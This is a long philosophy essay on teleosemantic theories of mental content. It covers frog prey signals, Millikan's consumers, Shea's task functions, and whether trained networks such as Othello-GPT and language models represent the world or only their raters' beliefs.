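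Schulte changes the theory so that it gives the answer *red*. He requires the signal to come from a constancy mechanism, which keeps a response the same while the sensory input varies. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you. The content is then the least disjunctive of the signal's normal causes, or the most immediate of these if several tie. Garson objects that a constancy mechanism is only one way to provide what Dretske asked for, and that the preference for undisjunctive causes is ad hoc. He also thinks the potassium case raises a different problem. Both sides agree that the signal is about the insect but disagree about which property it ascribes to the insect.

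An electrode may evoke a pattern that no moving object has ever produced. On Neander's theory, such a pattern can still have content if it has a place in a system of representations. According to the review *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental*, she allows for systems whose function is to produce analogs, states whose relations to one another mirror the relations among the things they stand for. Suppose that similar directions of movement produce similar patterns of activity in MT. A pattern midway between two familiar ones could then represent a direction midway between theirs, even if the animal and its ancestors had never seen anything move that way.

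### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan holds that selection or learning has fitted a representation's producer and its consumers to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and beavers nearby dive for cover. To find out what the splash represents, we first ask what the diving is for, which is escaping harm. We then consider the past occasions on which diving saved beavers and so helped to preserve the habit of diving at a splash. For diving to help on those occasions, the splashes had to match danger at about the same time and place, so that is their content.

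Millikan calls the match between splashes and danger a Normal condition for the consumers' success. She capitalizes the N as a reminder that Normal conditions may be rare. Danger must have been present on the occasions that explain why beavers still dive, but it doesn't matter how often they dived when there was none.

On Millikan's account, a signal's content comes from a rule that covers a whole set of signals. A honeybee's waggle dance varies in length and direction, and other bees fly a corresponding distance in a corresponding direction to look for nectar. The rule maps each dance to a location, so even a dance whose exact length and direction no bee has used before has a content. Neander's analogs can also cover unprecedented signals.

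Her theory deals with distal content more simply than Dretske's or Neander's. A frog can't live on light or retinal images, so its snapping could feed it only if its prey signal matched food. The theory also gives a clear answer for the bacteria, which survived because their magnets pulled them toward oxygen-free water. The bar magnet therefore makes them misrepresent where that water is.

Critics object that a consumer's success depends on many conditions. A frog's snap does it no good unless there is enough oxygen in the air, but the prey signal surely doesn't represent oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, and the oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. It is harder to exclude other conditions, such as that the fly is uninfected and that no crow is nearby. Frogs benefited from their snaps only when these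 conditions held, so the signal might seem to mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*.

Millikan answers that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing signals that match such a specific state, because it isn't sensitive to anything that carries information about infections and crows. But if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving speck is good evidence of a healthy fly, just as it is good evidence of food. Millikan therefore needs a notion of information on which the speck carries information about food but not about health. Her answer also makes content depend partly on the signal's producer, although many readers took her to base it on the consumer alone.

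### Papineau's desires

David Papineau also bases content on what a signal leads to, but his account of beliefs starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect for which evolution or learning selected that type of desire. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If you want food and a certain belief leads you to go to the fridge, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip will satisfy your desire if food is there.

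The more general version in *Teleosemantics* does not require desires. If a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In an animal with desires, each desire is a consumer, and E is whatever that desire is for. A desire for water has fulfilled its purpose once water is in the body, even if a stomach disorder prevents the water from benefiting the animal.

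Both versions face the objection that the truth of one belief rarely guarantees success. The success of the trip to the fridge also depends on where you think the fridge is, and on facts about gravity, which you may have no beliefs about. Papineau proposes to compare the many sets of beliefs in which a given belief occurs and work out what it contributes to the truth conditions of each. This accounts for the other beliefs but not for gravity. Novel desires also pose a difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, a desire that no process has selected for its effects. Papineau could answer that the man builds his desire out of concepts that acquired their contents in more ordinary desires and beliefs, but Papineau would have to explain in detail how this works.

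### The frog's prey signal

A healthy frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, edible or not. In toads, Garson explains, the signal involves a group of midbrain cells called T5(2) cells, which worms reliably activate. Neander thinks the firing of these cells represents a small, elongated object moving along its longest axis. A strip of the same size moving sideways would not fit this description.

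The circuit also malfunctions in a characteristic way. A frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. And the frog does not seem to make general use of what its eyes detect. Papineau cites research that found separate visual channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from looming threats. Lesions can disrupt these abilities separately. So the prey signal seems to serve only to guide prey-catching.

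On Neander's theory, the frog's signal means *small, dark, moving thing*. Such things cause the signal, and selection favoured the visual system for responding to them because they were nutritious often enough. But the system has never been sensitive to nutrition itself, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The frog differs in this respect from the imaginary toad, because potassium makes the insect red, whereas being nutritious doesn't make a fly small or dark.

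On Millikan's theory, the signal means *frog food*, because frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things gained nothing when these were specks of dirt. Papineau reasons similarly but arrives at *flying insect*, since he takes the prey-catching system's function to be catching insects.

Neander defends her answer by appealing to how scientists explain vision. Mainstream theories hold that the visual system first represents the surface features of objects and only then, if at all, the deeper properties that matter to survival. If the frog's first visual signal already meant *food*, nothing in the theory would be left to represent what the food looks like. Defenders of Millikan can reply that we also want to explain why frogs snap at all, and that this explanation has to mention food. I think each argument is right about the explanation it concerns, but they can't both be right about whether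 a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake.

Neander's answer leaves some room for error, although some early writers rejected it because they thought it left none. The brain-damaged frog that lunges at a hand misrepresents it, since a hand is not small. A healthy visual system can also misrepresent, as when a colour illusion makes something look red when it is not. Papineau objects that Neander does not count the healthy frog's snap at a speck of mud as an error. He attributes this to her assumption that a healthy trait cannot malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. But one can reject that assumption and still think that the frog has represented the mud correctly, as a small, dark, moving thing.

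### The kimu

Paul Pietroski devised a story in 1992 to show that a theory like Millikan's gives the wrong contents. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu with the mechanism enjoy being in state B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

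Pietroski thinks that B means *red*. Neander's theory implies the same, because the kimu's visual system responds to red and not to snorf. On Millikan's theory, B means something like *no snorf here*, because climbing saved the kimu only when B coincided with the absence of snorf. Pietroski's test is to imagine a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. The kimu will hurry to join the crowd, though they may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

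The flag shows what triggers B and what the kimu then do, which nobody disputed. Someone who thinks B means *no snorf here* will say that the flag has produced a fatal false signal. Millikan accepts this kind of content, and points out that a tortoise could never think of food as food if it could represent only the properties that affect its senses.

Papineau suspects that we tend to add general-purpose vision to the story, imagining that the kimu could also use their sight to find apples or avoid blood, as well as to watch the sunrise. If they could, B would have to match something that served all these purposes, and *red* would be a good candidate even on his theory. If B only gets them away from predators, *no snorf here* sounds less strange.

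This makes a signal's content depend on how many uses the signal has. Suppose an animal uses the firing of certain MT cells to follow moving things with its eyes, to catch them and to get out of their way. Each use succeeds only if something is moving upward, and the uses have little else in common. On both Neander's theory and Papineau's, the firing then means *upward movement*. The two theories assign different contents to the frog's signal and the kimu's because each of those signals has only one use.

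### What natural selection leaves undecided

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that what a signal was selected to do cannot determine exactly what it represents. Suppose the flies where a frog lives are all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, so if the signal's content depends on which description we choose, it isn't an objective fact about the frog.

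The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can have different effects, as a heart's pumping and thumping do. A fly's membership of the order Diptera neither affects a frog's retina nor nourishes the frog. So even if all and only flies were small, dark and moving, selection would not have favoured the detector for responding to Diptera as such.

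This excludes *fly*, but *small, dark, moving thing* and *frog food* both remain, because size, colour and movement caused the frog's response and nutrition caused the benefit. Neander illustrates the difficulty with an altered form of haemoglobin that spreads through a population of antelopes. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where better summer pasture improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to certain things, which helped the frog to catch them, which fed it. Neander picks out one link in this chain and Millikan another. Each rule gives a determinate answer, but the history of selection is the same on both, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

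Papineau tries to narrow the possible contents by appealing to a part's specific function. If we divide an animal into parts, and those into smaller parts, a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level where it first appears. The heart's specific function is to pump blood rather than to circulate oxygen, because if oxygen fails to circulate, the problem may be in the lungs. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system is supposed to catch insects, and if a caught insect goes undigested, the problem may be in the stomach. So the frog's signal does not mean *stomach filler* or *reproduction enhancer*. Papineau used to think the signal was indeterminate between such contents, but this argument changed his mind.

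The argument rules out effects that come later in the chain, but it leaves open how to describe the catching. When a frog catches a fly, it catches an insect, a piece of food and a small dark thing with the same flick of the tongue. Choosing among these descriptions seems to require something besides a specific function.

Other theorists combine the candidates or accept that the content is indeterminate. Nicholas Agar favours *small, dark, moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez thinks the signal represents the natural kind that explains why the properties tend to occur together, so the content is again something like *fly*. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts do not solve the problem and offers one based on explanation. Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy is real but no worse than vagueness, and that we have good reason to think it does not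 spread to human beliefs and desires. This indeterminacy would be tolerable in the electrode case, because if nothing is in view, the firing is false whichever of these contents it has.

### Consumers inside a brain

In a frog, the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue is an obvious consumer. MT cells signal to other neurons, which signal to yet others, and it is much less clear which of these is the consumer. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* discusses a worry that Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have raised about this. In a large network where every neuron affects some neurons and responds to others, we can describe a neuron's firing as a signal, as the receipt of a signal or as the sending of a further one, depending on how we divide up the network.

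Artiga replies that neuroscientists already investigate how the brain divides into mechanisms and which mechanisms provide input to others. For example, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area both help us to see faces. On one hypothesis, the occipital area does the early processing and the fusiform area uses its output to identify the face. On another, the fusiform area makes a rough first classification and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that something is a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. The researchers rarely use the words "sender" and "receiver", but their evidence bears on which area plays each role.

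Even if we know which neurons receive a signal, we still have to decide which job fixes its content. A neuron just downstream of an MT cell may have the job of firing when enough of its inputs are active. It can do that job perfectly while an electrode drives the MT cell and nothing moves. If this neuron were the only consumer that mattered, the signal would only have to match the activity of nearby cells, and it would not represent anything outside the head. For the signal to represent *upward movement*, it needs a consumer whose job goes badly when nothing is moving, such as a mechanism that steers the eyes.

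Papineau shows how content might pass through intermediate stages. A mechanism that detects edges may send its output to another that constructs representations of whole objects. The first mechanism's output represents edges because the second uses it in a way that suits edges, and the second's output represents objects because further mechanisms use it in a way that suits objects. The series presumably has to end in something that acts, since otherwise no stage would have a function that depended on the world.

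Millikan counts even simple mechanisms as consumers of a signal. She accepts that the height of the arms on a steam engine's governor represents the pressure in the cylinder, because the mechanism uses the height. By that standard, brains contain many consumers, and a single signal may have several with different requirements, which makes its content hard to settle. An MT cell's firing might represent *upward movement* for the mechanism that steers the eyes and something more specific for one that guides a hand.

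### Heemskerk's measure of information

A recent attempt to make content more determinate returns to mutual information, the averaged measure that Eliasmith uses. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that neuroscientists already rely on an unstated theory of content, which he calls maxMI. A signal represents whichever item, out of a set of candidates, it shares the most mutual information with. He adds three restrictions:

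1. The values of the signal must be ones that later stages of the system can use.
2. The values of the external item must be ones that the senses can tell apart.
3. The function of the subsystem that contains the signal must determine the set of candidates.

In a simplified example, a single neuron lets us recognise faces, and it might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. Heemskerk invents probabilities for each and obtains 1.147 for the eyes, 0.451 for the mouth and 0.230 for the ears. The eyes have the highest value, so the neuron represents the distance between them. The figures can only illustrate the method, because a neuron that is active a tenth of the time, as this one is, cannot share more than about 0.47 bits with anything, which is less than the figure for the eyes.

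The restrictions handle a case that the purely statistical theories could not, in which an electrode fires an MT cell on half of all trials. The eyes cannot distinguish strengths of current, and the visual system does not contribute to the animal's abilities by detecting current. Heemskerk can therefore exclude the current from the things the cell could represent.

However, the restrictions determine the content more than the measure does. Mutual information cannot increase along a chain in which each step depends only on the one before. If a face affects the neuron only through the retinal image, the neuron shares at least as much information with the image as with the face. To get the distal content, Heemskerk has to keep retinal images off the list, and he has to justify this by the system's function, which is to recognise faces. Similarly, if food affects the frog's prey signal only through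 its size, colour and movement, the signal shares at least as much information with these as with *frog food*. The measure therefore tends to favour Neander's answer unless something in the system's function excludes it.

Heemskerk also says that if a signal shares the same amount of mutual information with several candidates, its content is naturally indeterminate among them. The functions in his theory consist in what a part now contributes to the capacities of the whole, so on his theory a signal could have content without any history of selection.

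### Firing out of context

On both producer-based and consumer-based theories, a token inherits its content from a type with the right functions, so what caused the individual token doesn't affect what it means. When an electrode makes an MT cell fire, the firing still means *upward movement*. It is false if nothing in the relevant place is moving upward, and true by luck if something is.

A signal can also be false and still lead to success. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief is false because the function of that belief was to match its behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, an electrically induced signal could benefit an animal and still be false.

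Calling the artificial firing false assumes that it is a genuine signal of the usual type. If a falling branch frightens a beaver and it slaps the water, the slap is a genuine danger signal, but a false one. If someone instead throws a stone into the pond and the other beavers dive because the splash sounds like a slap, one could argue that the splash has no content at all, because no beaver produced it. Stimulating the retina is like frightening the beaver, since the rest of the visual system then produces its signal in the ordinary way. Stimulating the MT cell directly is an intermediate case, because the current bypasses every earlier stage but the cell itself still generates the firing. Anyone who calls that firing false has to hold that being generated by the cell is enough to make it a genuine signal.

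Where a signal has one specialised use, Neander's and Millikan's theories can give opposite verdicts on the same token:

| Situation | Neander's theory | Millikan's theory |
|---|---|---|
| A fly passes a frog | True | True |
| A speck of dirt drifts past a frog | True | False |
| An electrode sets off the frog's prey signal with nothing in view | False | False |
| An electrode sets it off while an edible fly sits motionless in the right place | False | True |
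| A frog with a damaged thalamus lunges at a hand | False | False |
| A kimu sees a red flag among snorf | True | False |
| An electrode puts a kimu into state B where there are no snorf and nothing is red | False | True |

The motionless fly is food, so the signal is correct if it represents what the tongue needs to catch, but incorrect if it represents what the eye evolved to pick out, because the fly isn't moving. An experimenter could set up this case with a real frog, and the frog might well get its meal. That wouldn't show which theory is correct, because both predict that the tongue will shoot out and that the fly will be nutritious. They disagree only about whether the frog's brain correctly represented what was in front of it.

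## Functions acquired by learning and training

A frog's prey signal could get its function from natural selection because frogs have hunted insects for millions of years. But experience shapes most signals in the mammalian cortex within one lifetime, and many of them concern things that none of the animal's ancestors met. People recognise traffic lights, microwave ovens and television celebrities, for example, and none of these affected which of our ancestors had children. If evolution were the only source of selected functions, it would be hard to see how anything in a brain could represent a traffic light. Philosophers call this the problem of novel contents. The problem also arises for artificial networks, because everything they can do comes from how people designed and trained them.

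### Selection among synapses

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau answer that selection also happens inside a brain. They imagine a rat in an unfamiliar place that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons responds to red, another responds to blue, and each connects through a synapse to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. Suppose the rat bites things of both colors and gets food only from the red ones, and its brain then keeps the synapse from the neuron that responds to red and eliminates the other. The surviving synapse has acquired the function of causing feeding, because that effect explains why it survived and the other did not. Its activity can now represent something, even if no rat had ever seen an edible red thing before.

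The dispute about the frog also applies to the rat. Activity at the synapse represents *edible* on Millikan's theory and *red* on Neander's. Garson and Papineau prefer *edible*, but they point out that both theories can use learned functions.

Some evidence suggests that brains work like this. An unexpected reward makes certain midbrain cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger. One plausible hypothesis is that dopamine strengthens whichever synapses were active in producing the rewarded behaviour. Neuroscientists understand the release of dopamine better than this strengthening.

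Justine Kingsbury objects that selection requires reproduction. If you consider two hypotheses and discard one, the other has persisted but not reproduced. Synapses don't reproduce either. A successful synapse may help its neuron form more synapses, but Garson and Papineau compare this to a woman who enjoys her first child so much that she has a second. The first child is a cause of the second but not its parent. They conclude that a thing can have a function without reproducing, as long as one of its effects caused it to persist when its rivals did not.

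Kingsbury thinks this account makes functions too common. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that rocks do not compete, since how fast one erodes does not affect how long another lasts. Synapses do compete. In zebrafish, nerve fibres from the eye compete for space in the brain, and a winning fibre can grow new branches and make new connections, so one round of selection builds on another. The reply seems adequate, although it means we can't tell whether a learned signal has a function of this kind without knowing how the learning works.

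Some learning involves no selection by effects. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, the neurons that respond to the bell become connected to those that respond to food, simply because they were active together. Garson and Papineau apply Millikan's idea of a derived function to such cases. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the evolved function of matching the animal to its background, so when a chameleon turns yellow on a yellow wall, its colour has the function of matching that wall, even if no chameleon has sat on a wall of that shade before. Similarly, dogs evolved a mechanism for picking up regularities, so the new connection can represent that food follows the bell.

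Learning can also create functions that conflict with what the learning mechanism evolved to do. Cocaine causes a large release of dopamine whether or not anything good has happened, and this strengthens the synapses that led the animal to take it. Garson and Papineau say these synapses have the function of leading the animal to cocaine. The dopamine system evolved because it helped animals secure real rewards, so this function can't come from evolution. If they are right, a training process can give a signal a function even if the training serves no biological purpose.

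Functions acquired by learning also complicate the electrode case. Suppose an experimenter often stimulates a monkey's MT cell just before juice becomes available at a lever, and the monkey learns to press the lever when the cell fires. The monkey's brain has strengthened a connection because that connection leads to pressing at the right time. On a consumer-based theory, the firing now represents *juice available* for the mechanism that controls the pressing, and this content is usually true. For the mechanism that steers the eyes, the firing still represents *upward movement*, which is false when nothing is moving.

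### Shea's task functions

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) offers a theory that covers both evolved and learned signals. He starts with what the whole system accomplishes and then asks what its internal states represent, rather than starting with a signal and looking for its function.

Some of the things a system gets done are robust. Shea counts an output F as a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if:

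1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs.
2. S produces F in a range of different relevant external conditions.

If an experimenter moves the target of a person's reach while their eyes are jumping from one point to another, the person doesn't notice, but the hand changes course and still arrives. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees recover their accuracy over a series of trials. Patients with damage to the cerebellum can correct a reach in mid-course but don't adapt to the goggles, which suggests that learning and correction depend on different mechanisms.

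A ball that shakes all the time will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but reaching the bottom is not a robust outcome function because the ball is not sensitive to any input. A mechanism that responds both to 20°C and to an increase in light is responding to different inputs in Shea's sense, while one that responds at 20°C and at 19.5°C is not.

Robust outcomes become functions of the kind Shea wants only if something has stabilised them. Larry Wright had proposed in 1973 that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. This is too generous, because it gives a function to a leaky gas hose that poisons everyone who comes to mend it and therefore goes on leaking. Shea instead lists three processes that can stabilise an output F:

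1. Producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
2. Producing F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it.
3. S is an organism, and producing F contributed directly to its survival.

All three processes apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Its ancestors left more descendants because they could find their food, the bird has learned from finding food, and it is alive partly because it found food before. Any one of these would be enough. The word "directly" picks out the outcome that mattered. When a macaque picks up a grape, it moves its arm and gets the grape, but only getting the grape contributes directly to its survival.

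A task function is an output that is robust and stabilised. Shea adds that a designer can take the place of the stabilising processes by building a machine that produces an outcome robustly.

The stabilising processes all happened in the past, though sometimes only a few minutes ago. Shea rejects basing functions on what would help the system in future, for two reasons. Almost any output would help in some circumstances, so there would be too many functions. And the fact that an output will help later can't explain why the system is producing it now. He is more permissive about what counts as feedback. Someone who learns to press a key for points has a task function even though points are not food, and we can attribute that function without explaining why points reinforce the habit.

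### A robot that uses correlation and a robot that uses a map

A system can have a task function without containing any representations. For example, an embryo may develop normally despite many disturbances just because it has several backup mechanisms. For representation, Shea also requires internal components whose relations to the surroundings help explain how the system achieves its task functions. He discusses two such relations, correlation and structural correspondence.

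One of Shea's examples of design is a robot that drives to a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. Blowing itself up doesn't help the robot survive or learn, so its function must come from its designer. Shea doesn't need to specify how it works, but suppose it runs on a straight track with the power source at the 70 cm mark. A counter goes up by one for every centimetre the wheels roll right and down by one for every centimetre they roll left. The robot subtracts the counter's value from 70 and drives that many centimetres.

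The counter's value correlates with the robot's position on the track, with how far the wheels have rolled and with the voltage in a sensor on the axle. Under Shea's theory, what the counter represents depends on which correlation plays an unmediated role in explaining how the robot achieves its task function. How far the wheels have rolled helps to explain this only because it is a guide to position. Position helps to explain it directly, because reaching the source consists in being at 70 cm. The counter therefore represents position.

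Suppose the robot is at 30 cm and someone uses a current to change the counter from 30 to 90. The robot drives 20 cm to the left and stops at 10 cm. It missed the source because the counter misrepresented its position. Or suppose someone picks the robot up at 30 cm and puts it down at 50 cm. Its wheels have not turned, so the counter still reads 30, and the robot drives 40 cm to the right and stops at 90 cm. If the counter represented how far the wheels had rolled, it would have been correct, and its content would not explain the failure. If it represents position, it was wrong by 20 cm, which is how far the robot overshot.

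In a building with many rooms, the robot would need something more like a map. It could have an internal node for each room and a link between two nodes wherever a door connects the rooms, and it could plan a route by following the links. During planning, activity in the kitchen node does not correlate with the robot's being in the kitchen, so correlation can't explain how planning succeeds. Planning relies instead on a structural correspondence between the links and the doors. If someone bricks up a door, the link for that door becomes false. Shea gives a similar account of the place cells a rat uses to navigate.

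Structural correspondences are as common as correlations, and most of them don't matter. The order of the nodes on the robot's circuit board might happen to match the ages of the carpets in the rooms. If nothing in the robot is sensitive to that order, the correspondence can't help it reach the power source, so the order represents nothing.

### Whether the parts belong together

One could object that Shea has joined several theories that don't fit together. Natural selection and learning favour particular outputs, but survival does not. Shea notes that an output that keeps an animal alive also preserves all the animal's other dispositions. Design need not involve any history of stabilisation. There is also a tension in letting the past determine what counts as success while the present mechanism determines which correlations explain it. If a bird used to find its hidden food by smell and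 now uses landmarks, it is not obvious why the history of the smell-based habit should affect what its landmark signals represent.

Shea replies that robustness, stabilisation and the right kind of internal mechanism tend to occur together for a reason. Learning makes an outcome more robust, a robust outcome is more likely to benefit the animal, and a mechanism that tracks the surroundings is a good way to achieve it. So we can expect a system with all three features to have many others, such as ways of weighing evidence and correcting for changes in the input. An explanation of the bird's behaviour can need both its past and its present mechanism and still be coherent. The past identifies getting the food as the outcome to explain, and the mechanism explains how the bird gets it.

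This reply works well for animals but less well for designed machines, whose functions depend on what someone wanted. Wants already have content, so a designer's intentions can't be part of the basic explanation of how anything comes to have content. Shea can avoid circularity by explaining the designer's thoughts in terms of learning and evolution, and then using those thoughts to explain the machine. But then the machine's standard of success comes from its designer, which is what critics say about language models.

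### One state of a network trained on game moves

A language model is an artificial network that has learned to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The same questions apply to a much simpler network, Othello-GPT, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in written lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board.

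In Othello, a player may put a disc on an empty square only if this traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change sides. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires knowing who owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a list of moves, encode whether each square is empty, held by the player whose turn it is, or held by the opponent. When they altered the activations so that a disc changed sides, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

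The state that encodes one disc as the opponent's might represent that the opponent has a disc on that square, that certain moves are legal, or that certain moves usually follow move lists like this one in the training data. We can't tell which from the state's correlations alone, because the list of moves determines the board, and the board determines which moves are legal.

We can separate the candidates by intervening. Suppose the first square in a row is empty, the second has an opponent's disc, and the next two have discs of the player to move. That player can legally move to the empty square, trapping one disc. A researcher alters the activations so that they encode the third square as the opponent's. The move would still be legal on the altered board, because it would trap two discs. If no other line through the third square affects which moves are legal, the legal moves are the same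 as before.

| Researcher's intervention | If the state represents who owns the disc | If it represents which moves are legal | If it represents which moves usually come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | True |
| The disc changes sides, which changes the legal moves | False | False | False |
| The disc changes sides, but the legal moves stay the same | False | True | True |

If a program wrote the lists by choosing legal moves at random, any legal move could come next. But if strong players wrote them, some legal moves would hardly ever come next, because they are blunders. A state that made the network predict a blunder could then be right about what was legal but wrong about what usually comes next.

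Shea's theory supports the view that the state represents the disc rather than the legal moves. Predicting legal moves is a robust outcome that training has stabilised, and the best explanation of how the network does this is that it first computes the board position and then computes which moves are legal. One disc can affect the legality of several moves, and its effect depends on the discs around it. If the state already represented the legal moves, the later stages of the network would not need to compute them.

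The statistical content is harder to exclude. Training compared the network's predictions only with the next move in the list, never with a board. Someone who thinks the state represents a statistic must assume that a state's function extends only to what training directly rewards. Those who think it represents the disc must assume that training can favour a state for tracking the board when the network predicts the list by tracking the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this second assumption. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting text, from the ultimate functions it performs by predicting text. The same issue arose with the frog's prey signal.

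One consideration supports the view that the state represents the disc rather than statistics of the move lists. Most lists of more than a few moves did not appear in training, so the network can't rely on how often each one continued in a certain way. It has to group different lists together, and the obvious way to describe a group is as the lists that leave this disc belonging to the opponent. A statistical description that explains the network's success therefore has to mention the board. If a program generated every game, though, nobody ever put a physical disc on a square, and the state represents a position in an abstract game.

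### From game moves to the world

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a chatbot's internal states to refer to things in the world, such as uranium or elections. The states must stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Neither condition requires the chatbot to understand anything or to be conscious.

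The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world because it affects them, so text carries a great deal of information about it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, appeal to probing, in which researchers train a simple program to read facts about the world from a model's activations. The model gets this information only through what people have written, but people also learn about much of the world through one another. Most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that indirect causal links are not the main problem, but he doubts that a language model has functions directed at particular things in the world.

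Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that training can give a language model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. One is about pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. If so, pre-training will favour states that do this tracking. They make this claim only for limited domains, because ordinary text is much less orderly than a list of legal moves in a game. Their clearest example is Othello.

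They place more weight on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In their simplified example, judges read pairs of answers and choose the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. This strengthens states that help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. The model may still make many mistakes. A state can have the function of tracking a fact and fail to do so, just as a vervet's eagle call can be false most of the time.

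Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is relatively marginal, since models are impressive mainly because of pre-training, and that it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model's states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states have content, since a simple animal can have such states and a complicated machine can lack them. I find this convincing, but it shows only that a small amount of training could give a state a function, not which function the state gets.

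Training a network may also not count as selection. The usual method calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly, so no connection has to persist at the expense of another. This is a problem for Garson and Papineau, whose accounts derive functions from competition among things that persist. A defender could reply that groups of connections compete for influence over the output, but that claim would need evidence about how training proceeds. Training fits more easily with Shea's definition, which requires only that producing an outcome contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.

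The case is weaker for functions that arise while a model is answering a prompt. For example, a user can give a model the numerical codes for several colours and ask for the code of another. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples set up a temporary goal, and that the model's processing then selects activations that suit that goal. But correct answers don't explain why the activations persist, because the model answers before anyone tells it whether it is right. If these activations have a function, it more plausibly comes from earlier training, much as the function of the chameleon's shade of yellow comes from the evolution of the colour-changing mechanism.

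A model's states can also represent the world through structural correspondence. Suppose a model's internal states for European cities form a pattern that matches the map of Europe. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that the states represent where the cities are only if the model exploits this correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. The pattern might be a by-product of which cities people mention together, in which case it would be like the order of nodes on the robot's circuit board. To help show whether the model uses the pattern, researchers could move the state for one city and check whether the model's answers about distances change to match.

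Such an experiment would not settle what the task is. A model that works only with text might seem to have only textual tasks, such as continuing a sentence plausibly. In that case, the pattern would help it match what people write about distances. Williams considers this a serious challenge, but he thinks text-based models might still represent the world, and that finding out will require evidence about particular models. His view requires that training has stabilised some task whose success depends on more than text.

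### Truth or the raters' beliefs?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects that premise for current models. It argues that the activations and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. (A feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers associate with a concept.) It also argues that fine-tuning then redirects these representations toward the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of a model's answers. On this view, a model can still be competent about the world, and even understand it, without having states that are directed at the world.

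This conclusion depends on the assumption that a state's function is to track whatever causes the reward. Suppose that all the judges believe a popular myth. Training will reward the model for repeating the myth and penalise it for denying the myth. Training therefore strengthens a state that tracks the judges' belief, and if the model repeats the myth, that state is doing what training favoured it for doing. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to say that the state's function is to track the truth and that it is failing to do so.

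Suppose three judges mark yes-or-no answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that always gives the true answer will please a randomly chosen judge 80% of the time, while one that always gives the majority's answer will do so 84% of the time. So if a model can predict the majority's belief from the text as well as it can predict the truth, training will slightly favour the majority's belief. With many independent judges this advantage almost disappears, because the majority is nearly always right. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, adding more judges doesn't reduce the advantage.

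Frogs kept their prey signal only because it got them real food, but training can preserve a model's states just because judges approve of the answers they produce. If the judges are mistaken, training will strengthen the states behind a false answer or weaken those behind a true one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' task is to reward accuracy, and that their approval is only a means to that end. Shea's account of design seems to support them. If developers design the training so that a model gives true answers in many different situations, giving true answers can be a task function of the model, even when mistaken judges reward something else. But this reply works only if the developers' intentions determine what the training is for.

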